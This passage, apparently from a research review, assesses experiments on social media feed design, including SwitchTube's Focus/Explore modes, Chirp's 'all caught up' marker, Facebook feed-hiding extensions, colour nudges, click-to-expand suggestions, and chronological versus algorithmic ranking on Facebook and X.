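This explanation is plausible, but the trial tested it only weakly. The researchers wanted to know whether people would switch to Explore against their own intentions, and their main evidence that people did not is the participants' own reports. Explore was also not very tempting, because its home page recommended the same popular videos to everyone. A toggle might fail with a home page that YouTube has spent years fitting to one person's tastes. Participants also knew that the researchers could see their searches and the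 titles of the videos they watched, which may have discouraged the viewing that a focus mode is supposed to prevent.

Lukoff and colleagues also return to their idea of an app that predicts the purpose of each visit. They suggest that the app start every session in Focus and use the first search to predict what the user wants. It would stay in Focus after a search for "flat tire" and switch to Explore after a search for "standup comedy."

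*ITO* (2026) reports a field study of a similar idea for web browsers. The system detects what the user is trying to do, and its focus mode interrupts when they stray. When participants were asked to pick descriptions of the focus mode, nine of the 11 chose "the system assisting me" and four chose "a restriction", with some choosing both. They generally felt in control despite the interruptions. All of them had already taken part in a lab study for the same project and had agreed in advance to do the field study, so they were probably more patient with the system than most people would be.

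### How much the SwitchTube comparison can show

Nobody in the trial compared SwitchTube with the real YouTube app. Explore stood in for the YouTube app but was worse, partly by design and partly because the researchers had no choice.

YouTube does not give outside apps access to people's personal recommendations, so Explore showed popular videos from categories such as music and comedy. YouTube also limited the team to 10,000 units of data access a day, and each search used 100, so everyone in the study had to share at most 100 searches a day. The team's request for more went unanswered, and personal contacts in management at Google could not get it approved either. The team eventually paid to use a different Google search service.

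The lack of personalised recommendations matters because recommendations of all kinds account for about 70% of viewing time on YouTube. Lukoff and colleagues expect that personalisation would have made Explore more relevant and more tempting, which would have raised its satisfaction score and perhaps lowered its goal alignment score. Their original prediction about satisfaction might then have been correct. Personalisation would probably also have increased the time people spent in Explore, making it more likely that they would have watched less in Focus than in Explore.

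The altered searches are a bigger problem for the agency ratings. One participant searched for Spanish-language music videos in Explore and couldn't find them, because the app was adding "viral" to everything he typed. He said he felt he had no control, partly because the search worked so badly. His complaint is little evidence of how endless recommendations or autoplay affected him, and the trial cannot show how much these features and the altered searches each contributed to Explore's low scores. Lukoff and colleagues treat the agency result mainly as a check that their versions had the intended effect. This is a sensible reading, and a more modest one than claiming that a search-first YouTube would give people 0.9 points more agency than the current app.

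Modifying a live site avoids this difficulty. Carnegie Mellon University's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused* describes a browser extension that lets people turn off attention-capturing features on the social media sites they already use. Users can compare the modified site with the original. But a browser extension does not affect phone apps, where much of the viewing happens.

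The order of the weeks creates a separate problem for Switch. The third week was partly meant to show how people used the toggle once they knew both modes, so everyone had to try Explore and Focus first. Switch's scores therefore include any effect of being in the third week. By then people had got used to a slightly clumsy app. They had also just spent two weeks confined to one mode at a time, and may have liked Switch simply because it ended that restriction. The pay was also highest at the end, at $50 for the last week and the final survey, compared with $15 for the first week. These factors could have raised Switch's scores, while boredom could have lowered them. The comparison between Focus and Explore does not have this problem, because their order varied.

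Participants' expectations may also have made them view Focus and Switch more favourably. The researchers kept the names "Focus" and "Explore" because they were easy to remember, but recognised that the names could influence what people thought of the modes. Someone who wants to waste less time on YouTube will probably like a mode called Focus. Another participant liked Switch partly because having the option was good "even if you don't use it". Studies of placebo controls give reason to expect such comments, and this trial had no comparison group with a toggle that did nothing.

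### A Twitter app with an end to the new posts

An earlier trial avoided the fixed order and included the kind of timer found on most phones. In *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?*, Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues (2022) tested Chirp, an app they built by modifying an open-source Twitter client. They wanted to know whether changes inside an app increase people's sense of agency more than tools that track screen time do.

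The researchers began by asking 129 Twitter users what made them feel most and least in control. In 88% of the responses about how Twitter organised the feed, users said it reduced their control. Responses about recommendations were more evenly split, with 57% negative. One person complained of spending too long on the app because they could never tell when they had caught up. Four designers then sketched 35 ideas, and the researchers developed six features from them.

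| Type | Feature | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Reading progress indicator | Displayed "You're all caught up" where the new posts ended |
| Internal | Custom lists | Hid the main feed and gave each list of accounts, such as sport or news, its own tab |
| Internal | Feed filter | Let users hide retweets, replies or original posts |
| Internal | Recommendation blocker | Removed posts from accounts the user did not follow |
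| External | Time limit dialog | Suggested closing the app after 20 minutes |
| External | Usage page | Displayed time spent, posts viewed and similar figures |

Each participant used four versions of Chirp for a week each: one with the internal features, one with the external features, one with both and one with neither. The order varied between participants. The plain version looked like the ordinary Twitter app, with one recommended post for every ten from accounts the user followed. Twitter, like YouTube, did not share its personalised recommendations with outsiders, so the researchers took the recommended posts from trending hashtags.

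The researchers analysed data from 31 of the 43 people who completed the four weeks. They excluded the other 12 for using Chirp on too few days, under a rule they had set before looking at the data. Those 12 averaged 5.7 minutes a day on Chirp, compared with 13.4 minutes for the rest. The results therefore describe people who kept opening Chirp, whether because they liked it or because they wanted the payment.

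While using the app, people rated how in control they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The internal features raised these ratings by a small but statistically significant amount. The external features had no significant effect, and adding them to the internal ones made no detectable difference. Time spent in the app did not differ significantly between the four versions.

This design addresses one objection to SwitchTube. Participants received a tutorial every week about the features in their new version, so they might have reported more control simply because the features were new. But the timer and the usage page were also new and came with the same kind of tutorial, and they didn't raise the ratings, so novelty alone is an unlikely explanation. People may still have expected more from custom lists than from a timer. Including a non-working version of the lists would have helped to test this.

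### What the marker did

The "You're all caught up" marker restored a stopping point that infinite scroll had removed. It was less restrictive than a cap because people could still scroll on to old posts. In the versions with the marker, people spent significantly less time on posts they had already seen. Nearly three quarters of participants said the marker made them feel more in control, and eight of the 11 interviewees said it did so consistently.

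The marker probably worked so well because people wanted to know where the old posts began. Almost nobody opens Twitter to reread them, so most people could stop there without having to resist anything. A message after every thirtieth TikTok video would look similar, but people would then have to resist a video that was new and possibly very good.

It also depended on a feed that could run out. Chirp's main feed came from accounts the user followed, and the versions with the marker also removed recommended posts. A feed that draws on strangers' posts from the whole platform practically never runs out of new posts. To use the same marker, its designers would have to place it after the last post from followed accounts or after an arbitrary number of posts. The second option is a capped feed, and users may not trust a message there that they have seen everything.

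Participants liked the custom lists even more. Ten of the 11 people interviewed were entirely positive about them, and the lists scored highest in the weekly surveys. One person valued being able to read the news without seeing everybody's opinion of it. The lists let people decide what to read before they started reading. Playlists did much the same for the YouTube users who called them a good place to stop.

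However, Zhang and colleagues tested the internal features only as a bundle, so the rise in agency during use could have come from the lists, the marker or something else. They also tested four internal features but only two external ones, and the two sets may not have been equally well designed. The researchers say their results apply to these sets, not to internal and external features in general.

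### Timers for other people

The time limit dialog was the least popular feature, and six of the 11 people interviewed had a very negative experience of it. One had set aside half an hour to read a list they had made, and found the interruption patronising. The dialog could not distinguish this from half an hour of aimless scrolling. Participants were less critical of the usage page, which gave them information and left the decision to them.

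Several participants volunteered that Chirp's timer would suit people with less self-control. They may have been flattering themselves, since the YouTube survey suggests that people credit their own willpower when things go well. Or they may have been right, since a timer is of little use to people who don't want to stop, and only six of the 31 participants wanted to use Twitter less. Six wanted to use it more, and 19 were happy with their current use. Everyone in the SwitchTube trial wanted more control over their time, and a similar group might have appreciated Chirp's timer more.

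In *Nudging Users or Redesigning Interfaces?*, Monge Roffarello and De Russis compared nudges with redesigned home pages that separated out "guilty pleasure" recommendations. In a three-week study of 14 people, both reduced time spent and passive scrolling, and participants preferred the nudges because they left the rest of the app unchanged. Chirp's users said nearly the opposite, although the nudges in this study may have been much better than a box that appears after 20 minutes.

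Some tools limit only one part of an app. According to *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), earlier researchers found that limits on particular features, such as the feed, reduced passive use more than limits on whole apps. How precisely a tool targets the unwanted activity may matter more than whether it is built into the app.

### Time spent as a measure of success

In both trials, people felt more in control of an app without clearly using it less. Anyone who judges a redesign by time saved could miss this benefit, as could a platform that treats more time spent as a sign of happier users.

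SwitchTube's three versions illustrate both mistakes. A platform that wanted to maximize use would choose Focus, at 145 minutes a week, and drop Switch, at 107. A designer who wanted to cut screen time would choose Switch and rank Focus last, below even Explore, which was built to distract people. Users rated Switch highest and Explore lowest. The differences in minutes may partly be chance, but they don't suggest that either more or less time reliably indicates a better version. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion.

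Averages can also hide changes in individual behaviour. One Chirp user said they used the app less with custom lists because there was less to read, while another said they opened it more often because it had become more useful, and both were pleased. Since some participants wanted more Twitter and others wanted less, no single change in the average could have counted as success for all of them. The trial found no difference in total time, but with only 31 people it could easily have missed a moderate increase or decrease.

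*The CAST-framework* (2026), a proposal for how to measure social media use, argues that a drop in how often people open an app does not establish that they are healthier or functioning better, so researchers need to measure those outcomes too. It also warns that people's own estimates of their use agree only moderately with what their devices record.

Time still matters to many users, though, including many in the survey from which SwitchTube's participants came. The trial did not show whether the app helped people spend less time on YouTube, because it recorded only the minutes in SwitchTube itself. Even in Focus, these came to about a quarter of the time that participants said they normally spent in YouTube's own mobile app. Lukoff and colleagues suggest that people may have treated Explore as a poor copy of YouTube, and used Focus and Switch more often in place of YouTube. If so, the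 extra minutes in Focus could have replaced time on YouTube, and people's total time across the two apps could have stayed the same or even fallen.

The missing total also weakens an argument that Lukoff and colleagues offer to designers who have to persuade an advertising-funded company. They suggest pointing out that Focus did not reduce time in the app, while noting that personalised recommendations might have changed this. A company would want to know how total viewing changed across all its products. People in Focus also started a third fewer videos, which could matter to a business that sells advertisements between videos.

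Both teams recommend measuring users' sense of agency instead of the minutes they spend. In his thesis, Lukoff warns that if apps were judged by how much control people felt, some designers would learn to produce the feeling without the control. People keep pressing the "close door" button in lifts where it does nothing, and modern slot machines can be programmed to show near misses, which make players feel they can influence a result the machine has already settled. Lukoff thinks such illusions are fairly rare in this area, because the YouTube users he studied mostly felt a lack of control where they did lack it. He still suggests measuring agency together with whether people achieve their long-term goals. He would not want goals to be the only measure either, and imagines a robot suit that makes its wearer do everything they had planned but leaves them no sense of having done it.

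In the SwitchTube study, the goal alignment rating was meant to be this second measure. But people gave it within the same few seconds as the other two ratings, and the versions ranked in the same order on all three. The researchers also found it hard to decide whether some interview comments were about agency, satisfaction or goals. All three ratings may largely reflect one overall impression of the session. If so, the goal rating would do little to help identify an app that only made people feel in control.

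Viewing records would be a more independent check. Before the trial, participants told the researchers how they wanted to change their viewing, such as by watching more educational videos, and the app recorded every title they played. The researchers asked the 16 people they interviewed whether each version had helped with that change, but they did not compare the titles with the goals. They have published a list of 2,063 video plays for others to study, but it does not identify who watched what, to protect participants' privacy, so outsiders cannot make the comparison either.

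## Experiments that shorten, hide or slow a feed

Researchers often use browser extensions to hide or interrupt a feed. Unlike SwitchTube and Chirp, an extension works on the real Facebook or YouTube site, so users keep their own friends, subscriptions and recommendations and lose only the feature the researchers want to test. However, users can usually still see the full feed on their phones.

### Hiding or emptying the Facebook feed

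In early 2018 the Chrome Web Store offered at least 50 extensions for people who wanted more self-control on Facebook, and 27 of them hid the newsfeed. *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) compared hiding the newsfeed with reminding people why they had opened Facebook. The 58 participants were Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them.

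The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group lost the newsfeed but kept the rest of the site. The second group had to type a reason each time they opened Facebook. One to three minutes later, a banner repeated what they had typed and slowly grew to cover more of the screen until they pressed a snooze button. For the third group, the background changed from light grey to white, which the researchers expected to have no effect. Each change lasted two weeks, with two weeks of ordinary Facebook before and after, and software logged what the students did on their laptops throughout.

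The white background was a kind of placebo, which the SwitchTube and Chirp trials lacked. It controls for the effects of being in a study and of seeing the site change. It controls less well for the effect of expecting the change to help, since few students are likely to have expected a white background to improve their concentration.

The reminders and the hidden feed both helped students stay on task and use Facebook more as they intended. The reminders reduced scrolling, the number and length of visits, and total time on the site. Hiding the feed reduced scrolling, visit length and likes, but Lyngs and colleagues do not list fewer visits or less total time among its effects. With only about 19 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate reduction in either.

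The difference in visits makes sense, though. The logs contain about 120,000 visits to a Facebook tab, roughly 50 per student per day, and many were probably quick checks out of habit. A student finds the feed missing only after she has opened Facebook, whereas the reminder made opening it more of a nuisance.

Students often found the reminders annoying, and some without a feed were afraid of missing information. Afterwards they suggested controls for filtering the feed as well as removing it.

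*Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox* (Purohit, Bergram and colleagues, 2023) tested an extension that automatically unfollows all of a Facebook user's friends, pages and groups. Facebook normally fills the feed with posts from all of them. To stop seeing a friend's posts without ending the friendship, a user has to go to that friend's profile and unfollow them, and the average user follows more than 300 friends, pages and groups. The extension took 5 to 15 minutes to unfollow a list of 300 and left little in the feed except sponsored posts.

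The field experiment had 138 participants in three groups. On the "strict diet", the extension unfollowed everyone, and did so again whenever the user refollowed someone or added a new friend. On the "self-regulated diet", users also started with an almost empty feed but could refollow anyone. The third group kept their usual feeds.

The strict diet cut time on Facebook by 64% and the self-regulated diet cut it by 39%. The researchers measured time in both the browser and Facebook's iPhone app. Unfollowing changes the user's account, so the feed was just as empty on their phone. Unlike the Oxford students, these users could not avoid the diet by switching devices.

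We can't tell from the number of minutes alone whether the extra 15 minutes in this example were time with people the user wanted to hear from or the start of a return to old habits. Participants reported good and bad experiences with the diets, including greater awareness of their own behaviour and a fear of missing out.

The self-regulated diet resembles click-to-expand in that users see little until they ask for more. But on the diet they ask for a particular person or group, and only once. Someone can refill her feed on a calm Sunday afternoon with the ten people she cares about, and she will see only those ten late on Monday night. With a button for more suggestions, she decides when she is most tempted, and then sees whatever the algorithm ranks next.

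Emptying the feed may also fail to help some of the people who most need support. Lyngs and colleagues cite research by Facebook staff on users who said they lacked control over their Facebook use and that it harmed their sleep, relationships or work. These users spent more time on Facebook than others did, especially at night, but they spent more time looking at profiles and less time browsing the newsfeed. Facebook has an interest in this result, so independent confirmation would be useful, but outsiders rarely get access to the server logs the research relied on.

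### Colour cues and stop buttons

A gentler approach leaves the feed in place and makes the scrolling more noticeable. The three-week study by Monge Roffarello and De Russis tested this with inControl, an extension that gradually darkened the background of Facebook or YouTube as the user scrolled. It also tested redesigned sites that opened with a plain home page, which on YouTube was little more than a search bar. The 14 participants, all university students, used the ordinary sites for a week, then the extension and the redesigned sites for a week each, in varying order.

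*Redesign and Nudging Strategies for Digital Wellbeing on YouTube* (Fracchia, 2023), a master's thesis they supervised, describes a similar trial of an extension called TubeWizard on 14 people with an average age of 22.5. One version turned the background red as people scrolled or let videos autoplay, and put a red border round advertisements. The other added a "Stop loading new contents" button at the bottom of the home page. Pressing it brought up a second button to resume loading. Other buttons paused the countdown to the next video and hid advertisements for half an hour. Participants used each version for four days, after four days on ordinary YouTube.

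The table gives average minutes per day on each site.

| Trial and site | Ordinary site | Plain home page or added buttons | Colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| inControl, Facebook | 213 | 67 | 80 |
| inControl, YouTube | 287 | 300 | 189 |
| TubeWizard, YouTube | 70 | 61 | 47 |

The colour cue was associated with a drop of about a third or more in all three rows. The other changes had mixed results. Time on Facebook fell by about two thirds when the feed moved to a separate page, but time on YouTube rose slightly when the home page became a search bar. People also watched more in Focus, the search-first version of SwitchTube, than in the version full of recommendations. Neither increase is reliable alone, but together they make it harder to assume that a search bar will cut viewing.

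These figures need considerable caution. Participants always used the ordinary site first, so anything that changed over the following days, such as a deadline or the novelty of being observed, could look like an effect of the extension. Use varied enormously between people, and neither report includes a statistical test of the differences in time. The inControl students also appear to have spent more than eight hours a day on Facebook and YouTube combined during the first week. This is hard to believe of people who were also studying, and the log may have counted tabs that were open but not in use. If so, some of the reduction could come from students closing tabs they were not looking at.

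Monge Roffarello and De Russis treat a rise in clicks per minute as a sign that people used Facebook more actively. The rate went from 2.84 on the ordinary site to 4.46 with the plain home page. But people spent far fewer minutes on the site, so total clicks fell from roughly 600 a day to 300. The plain page also put the feed behind a link, so some of the clicks were needed just to reach it. On YouTube, clicks per minute went down.

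With the buttons, people in Fracchia's study played an average of 6.1 videos a day, down from 14.6, but their viewing time fell by only 13%. Dividing average viewing time by the average number of videos gives about 5 minutes per video before and 10 minutes after. People using SwitchTube's Focus mode also started fewer videos and stayed longer with each. This could mean that people chose more carefully, although playing long videos in the background would produce the same numbers.

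It is less clear that the stop button caused this. Participants pressed it an average of 1.01 times, compared with 1.64 for the autoplay pause and 0.94 for the button that hid advertisements. One press might be enough to end an evening's scrolling, but participants received all three buttons together, so their effects cannot be separated. The trial also does not show what happens when a platform switches autoplay off, because the next video still started by itself unless the viewer pressed something, and YouTube already had a cancel button for that. SwitchTube's Focus mode did remove autoplay, but it also removed the related videos.

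In both trials, people preferred the colours. Several inControl users complained that the plain home pages removed useful functions, and one missed using YouTube's suggestions to find videos similar to the ones they had searched for. TubeWizard's users said the colours increased their sense of agency more than the buttons did. Two of them said the colours had made them realise they were wasting time without noticing.

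The change of colour gave people a greater sense of agency than a new set of controls, perhaps because the darkening page drew attention to their own scrolling, which they could stop at once. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, explaining a recommender without letting people adjust it did not increase their sense of agency, but those explanations were about a system that people could not change.

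The participants' feedback may also have been generous, because Fracchia recruited them through WhatsApp groups of people he knew. Nearly all said they would consider keeping the extension, but twelve days is too short to find out whether they would have, or whether a red background still gets someone's attention in the third month.

### Three suggestions and a button

None of these trials compared an endless feed with the click-to-expand design that Lukoff and colleagues drew for their participants in Seattle, which shows three suggestions followed by a button for more. TubeWizard comes closest, but its users got an endless page unless they decided to stop it, whereas a click-to-expand page stops by default.

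That matters most for people who scroll without thinking. They are unlikely to press a stop button, because they would first have to notice what they are doing. A list that ends after three videos makes them notice. A click-to-expand feed would therefore probably reduce scrolling more than TubeWizard's button did. It would probably also irritate people more, since TubeWizard's users saw a stopped page only when they had asked for one.

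Other research has tested the two parts of the design separately. The first part, the short list, relates to choice overload, the idea that a large set of options can be harder to choose from and leave people less satisfied with what they pick. A good recommender can add to this difficulty because it fills the list with things the user would like. Choosing one of twenty appealing films means giving up nineteen others, whereas a list with a few poor films is easier to narrow down.

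Bollen, Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Graus studied this question in film recommendations in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (2010). According to *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), they examined how a list's variety and attractiveness relate to the difficulty of choosing and to satisfaction with the choice. They suggested including some lower-quality items to make the list seem more varied and leave people happier with their choice. In *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (2016), Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg found that small, varied lists satisfied people as much as the usual list of top-scoring films did, and took less effort to choose from.

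This supports short lists, provided that the items differ from one another. If a platform only cuts its existing ranking after the third item, the user may get three versions of the same thing, and a user who wanted something else has to press the button every time. A designer who shortens the list should probably also change how the system chooses the items.

A recommender can also show too few suggestions. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment that varied how many personalised recommendations 1.6 million customers of an online retailer saw. As the number increased, customers became more likely to buy one of the recommended products, and then less likely. A sample this large can detect small effects that a laboratory study would miss, and the purchases were real. But purchases are the retailer's goal, and the number of products that sells the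 most may not leave customers most satisfied. The best number for a shop is also weak evidence of the best number for a video app.

People on a feed also differ from shoppers and film viewers because they keep choosing. Someone picking a film for the evening chooses once, while someone on YouTube watches a video for six minutes and then chooses again. If three well-chosen suggestions make each choice easier, they could keep a person watching for longer, because tiring choices are one reason people leave. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect the opposite, since fewer thumbnails mean fewer chances to tempt someone to stay. Studies of choice overload cannot show which effect is larger, because they stop at the first choice.

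The most relevant experiment on click-to-expand is in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) asked people recruited online to find a film they would like to watch immediately, on a site with rows of posters like those on Netflix. Depending on the version, people opened a box with more details either by hovering over a poster or by clicking an information button. The researchers also varied whether each poster had a caption with the title, year, genre and rating. Each person used two versions that differed in only one of these two features, and the analysis covers 444 of the 578 people who finished.

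Having to click made people look closely at fewer films. Schnabel and colleagues measured this by counting how often someone clicked for details or hovered over a film for at least two seconds.

| Poster | Films examined closely when hovering was enough | Films examined closely when a click was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Without caption | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| With caption | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Requiring a click instead of a hover reduced close examination by about 30%, even though a click takes hardly any effort. On average, people preferred hovering and rated it lower for mental and physical demand, frustration and overall effort. The most common reason people gave for preferring clicking was that it let them focus on one film at a time.

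The click did not seem to harm the outcome. In both versions, people took about the same time to decide, scrolled past a similar number of films and gave their final choices similar ratings. The ratings are slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers had excluded anyone who rated their chosen film three or lower out of seven.

This mildly supports adding a click-to-expand button to feeds. It suggests that a single click can change how much people look at without leaving them with something worse, although they will like the interface less. A platform that tested the button by asking users which version they preferred might well reject it. However, everyone in the experiment was paid about $1.80 to complete a task, and they had no reason to keep looking at films once they had found a good one. Someone who is enjoying a feed has a reason to press the button every time. The click in the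 experiment also opened details of only one film, whereas a click on a feed would bring up a new set of tempting items.

Schnabel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion for designers. To give the recommender more data to learn from, they recommended making information as easy to reach as possible, and advised news sites with "click for more" links to consider replacing the click with hovering. This gives platforms a reason to avoid friction besides any interest in keeping people on the site. The advice is sound if the aim is to learn quickly what attracts someone's interest, but it doesn't help distinguish that from what the person values on reflection.

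A direct test of the Seattle design would need at least an endless feed, a feed that ends after three suggestions, and one with three suggestions and a button. Comparing the last two would show what the button adds. Researchers would also need to ask people why they had opened the app, to find out whose viewing the button reduced.

### When the novelty wears off

Prompts and delays become less effective as people get used to them. Zhao, Li and Sobolev (2024), in *Digital Wellbeing Redefined*, describe how users come to ignore or dismiss repeated reminders, and recommend varying their wording, content and timing. They propose a concept for a tool called PauseNow, which would learn a person's habits, detect when they had drifted from what they meant to do, and choose among several kinds of reminder. They report no trial of it. Varying the prompts should slow habituation, but unfamiliar interruptions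 take more effort to deal with, and even a familiar one annoyed the Oxford students.

Hiding a feed works differently, because it leaves the user nothing to dismiss or remember to do. *I finally felt I had the tools to control these urges* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2024) shows this difference clearly in a study that let students pick their own tools. The researchers ran online workshops with the counselling service at Oxford, and 280 students agreed to let them use the data. In about 70 minutes, students wrote down what bothered them about their use of phones and computers, sorted cards describing 13 strategies, and committed to trying one or two. The strategies included blocking websites, hiding distracting features, limiting notifications and turning the screen grey.

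One to three months later, 146 of the students answered a follow-up survey. The typical respondent had tried three strategies and was still using two, and 95% were still using at least one. Among people who had tried hiding distracting features on websites, 55% called it very useful, the highest share for any strategy. Only 54% of those who had tried a grey screen were still using one. The least popular strategy was replacing distractions on the web with a to-do list, and 37% said this was not useful at all.

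Interviews with 25 of the students suggest why hidden feeds lasted. Tools that students had to start each time, such as a timer for periods of work, took continued effort, while those they could set up once and forget tended to stay in place. One student no longer thought about the missing feed when opening the apps: "it's like I just don't have a newsfeed anymore". Another had installed an extension that covered the Facebook and YouTube feeds with motivational quotes, and said that covering the feeds helped but the quotes themselves didn't help much.

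A cap that stays on until someone changes it should benefit from the same inertia. A button for more suggestions benefits less, because the user has to decide again on every visit. A toggle for the ranking objective could benefit if the app saves the setting, since one good decision can then last for months. If the app returns to the platform's preferred ranking each time, the user has to keep remembering to change it.

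The students' scores for digital self-control rose by 7.9 points on a scale from 12 to 60. This is a large increase, but only 52% of the students replied, and those who had found the workshop useless may have been less likely to do so. When Lyngs and colleagues assumed that nobody else had changed at all, the average gain fell to about 4 points, which is still substantial. However, they had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up for such a workshop when things are at their worst, so some of them would have improved anyway.

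The benefit may also fade. The increase was larger among students who answered after one month than among those who answered after three. These were different students, so the gap may have another cause, but some interviewees also said the benefit had faded for them. One had felt in control at first but had since "let it slip".

Students ended up with very different mixes of tools. Among the 114 who were still using two or more strategies, 91% of the combinations were used by only one student each, and only four students shared the most common one. This variety is a good argument for offering people a choice. It also shows that an average can reveal little about a single tool. For example, assigning a grey screen to all 280 students would have shown mainly that it does not suit most people.

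*Improving Your Relationship with Social Media May Call for a Targeted Approach*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes students who ran experiments on themselves. Most restricted one part of their social media use. Some set time limits, some avoided a particular feature such as the newsfeed, and some made an app harder to open, for instance by moving it off the phone's home screen. Students who made broader changes, such as deleting apps, tended to benefit less. The center suggests this is because many students already had a good idea of which part of their use was harming them. But the students chose their own treatments and judged the results themselves, so those who made targeted changes may have benefited more because they knew themselves better from the start.

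People who choose to use a tool can also stop using it. Lyngs and colleagues discuss HabitLab as an example of what happens when researchers judge tools only by time saved. In a comparison of twelve interventions for Facebook, the most effective one closed the tab after 60 seconds and saved twice as much time as the runner-up, which blocked the site after a period the user had chosen. Lyngs and colleagues point out that a complete ban would be the best tool by that standard. But a strict tool saves no time once someone uninstalls it.

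An extension that hides a newsfeed has to find it in the page's code. If the platform rearranges the page, the extension stops working and the feed returns without the user choosing to bring it back. Purohit writes in *Design, Development and Evaluation of Digital Nudges for Digital wellbeing* that changing the internal design of a social media platform is challenging and that the companies keep altering their interfaces. If the extension fails, the student who no longer thought about the newsfeed could see it again without having a habit of resisting it.

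People might also respond to a restricted feed by scrolling somewhere else. Most of these trials recorded only the site they had changed, so they could not have detected this, but evidence from other work is fairly reassuring. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 580 people deactivated Facebook for four weeks. They spent less time on other social media than the 1,081 people in the comparison group, and more time with family and friends and watching television. HabitLab's developers also found that helping people on one device had no harmful side effects on another. In the Oxford workshops, students' own estimates of their daily laptop time fell by a median of an hour, while the median change for phones was zero.

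The effects of leaving Facebook altogether may not be a good guide to the effects of a shorter feed, though. Someone whose feed ends after three videos is already using the phone and can open another app with one tap, while someone who has deactivated their account has no reason to pick up the phone to see what is new.

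## Large experiments that change the ranking on live platforms

Experiments that change the order of posts have been much larger than the trials that hid or slowed a feed, most of which involved fewer than 200 people. The ranking experiments leave the feed endless, so they are evidence about ranking objectives rather than about caps or expand buttons. Researchers ran nearly all of them to study politics, but also measured time spent and satisfaction.

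### Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative to engagement ranking because it needs no predictions about the user. That also makes it an obvious way to comply with laws that require a feed without profiling. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested one with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They randomly gave some participants the usual ranking and others a feed with the newest posts first.

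Over three months, the chronological feed substantially reduced both time and activity on the platforms. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21% (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Both groups used the platform more than average, so light users might have reacted differently.

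The experiment is also dated, because platforms have since added many more posts from accounts users don't follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts would remove all of those posts. Switching users to one today could therefore have a larger effect on time spent, or a smaller one if people have come to resent the added posts.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on American users recruited that summer through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability and paid them to stay on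 it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Because the researchers knew which feed each person had started on, they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

| Feed before the experiment | Switch tested | Effect on engagement (standard deviations) | Used X no less than before: stayed on old feed | Used X no less than before: switched |
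|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | To algorithmic | +0.14 | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Algorithmic | To chronological | −0.06 | 80.5% | 78.9% |

A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and effects of this size are small. The effects of turning the algorithm off were not statistically significant. The estimates are uncertain enough that the gap between 0.14 and 0.06 could easily be chance, so turning the algorithm on may not matter more than turning it off.

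Neither switch significantly changed people's wellbeing. This is weak evidence of how much they liked the feeds, since someone can find one feed much worse than another and still be just as happy with life.

The users who started on the chronological feed are the most interesting for user control, because it was not the default and most of them had presumably chosen it. Those whom the researchers moved back to the algorithm were more likely to keep up their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. These figures can't show whether the users had been wrong to turn the algorithm off. They may have done so because it kept them on X for longer than they liked, as the two-self models would suggest, but a company that judged feeds by use would conclude that switching had been a mistake.

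### Why the newest posts may not be the most valued

Researchers often compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, but a chronological feed only sorts by time and may not be what people would want on reflection. Suppose a woman follows five news outlets that each post 40 times a day and 50 friends who each post once a week. The outlets produce 200 posts a day and her friends about seven. If she reads the latest 50 posts, she can expect fewer than two from friends, even if friends are the reason she opened the app. A feed ranked by what she would value on reflection would put her friends first, and a feed ranked for engagement might well do so too.

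In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%. But it increased posts from untrustworthy sources, which made up about 2.6% of the average feed, by 68.8%, and political content by 15.2%. Few users would have wanted this combination of changes.

Switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove the algorithm's earlier influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, and that people kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed just as they would if the user had found the activists unaided.

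X's algorithmic feed both reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra engagement came from each change. The switch also offers no suitable option for people who want help finding the best posts from accounts they follow but dislike seeing posts from strangers.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in a third of the runs. Users also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they followed. The simulation counts users as following only the accounts they had retweeted in the previous month, which is a crude stand-in for a real feed. Evenly spread attention also differs from what users value on reflection, since most people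 don't value everyone they follow equally.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to testing considered value. In February 2023 they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. Everyone judged tweets from both feeds, so the researchers did not need to assign people to one or the other.

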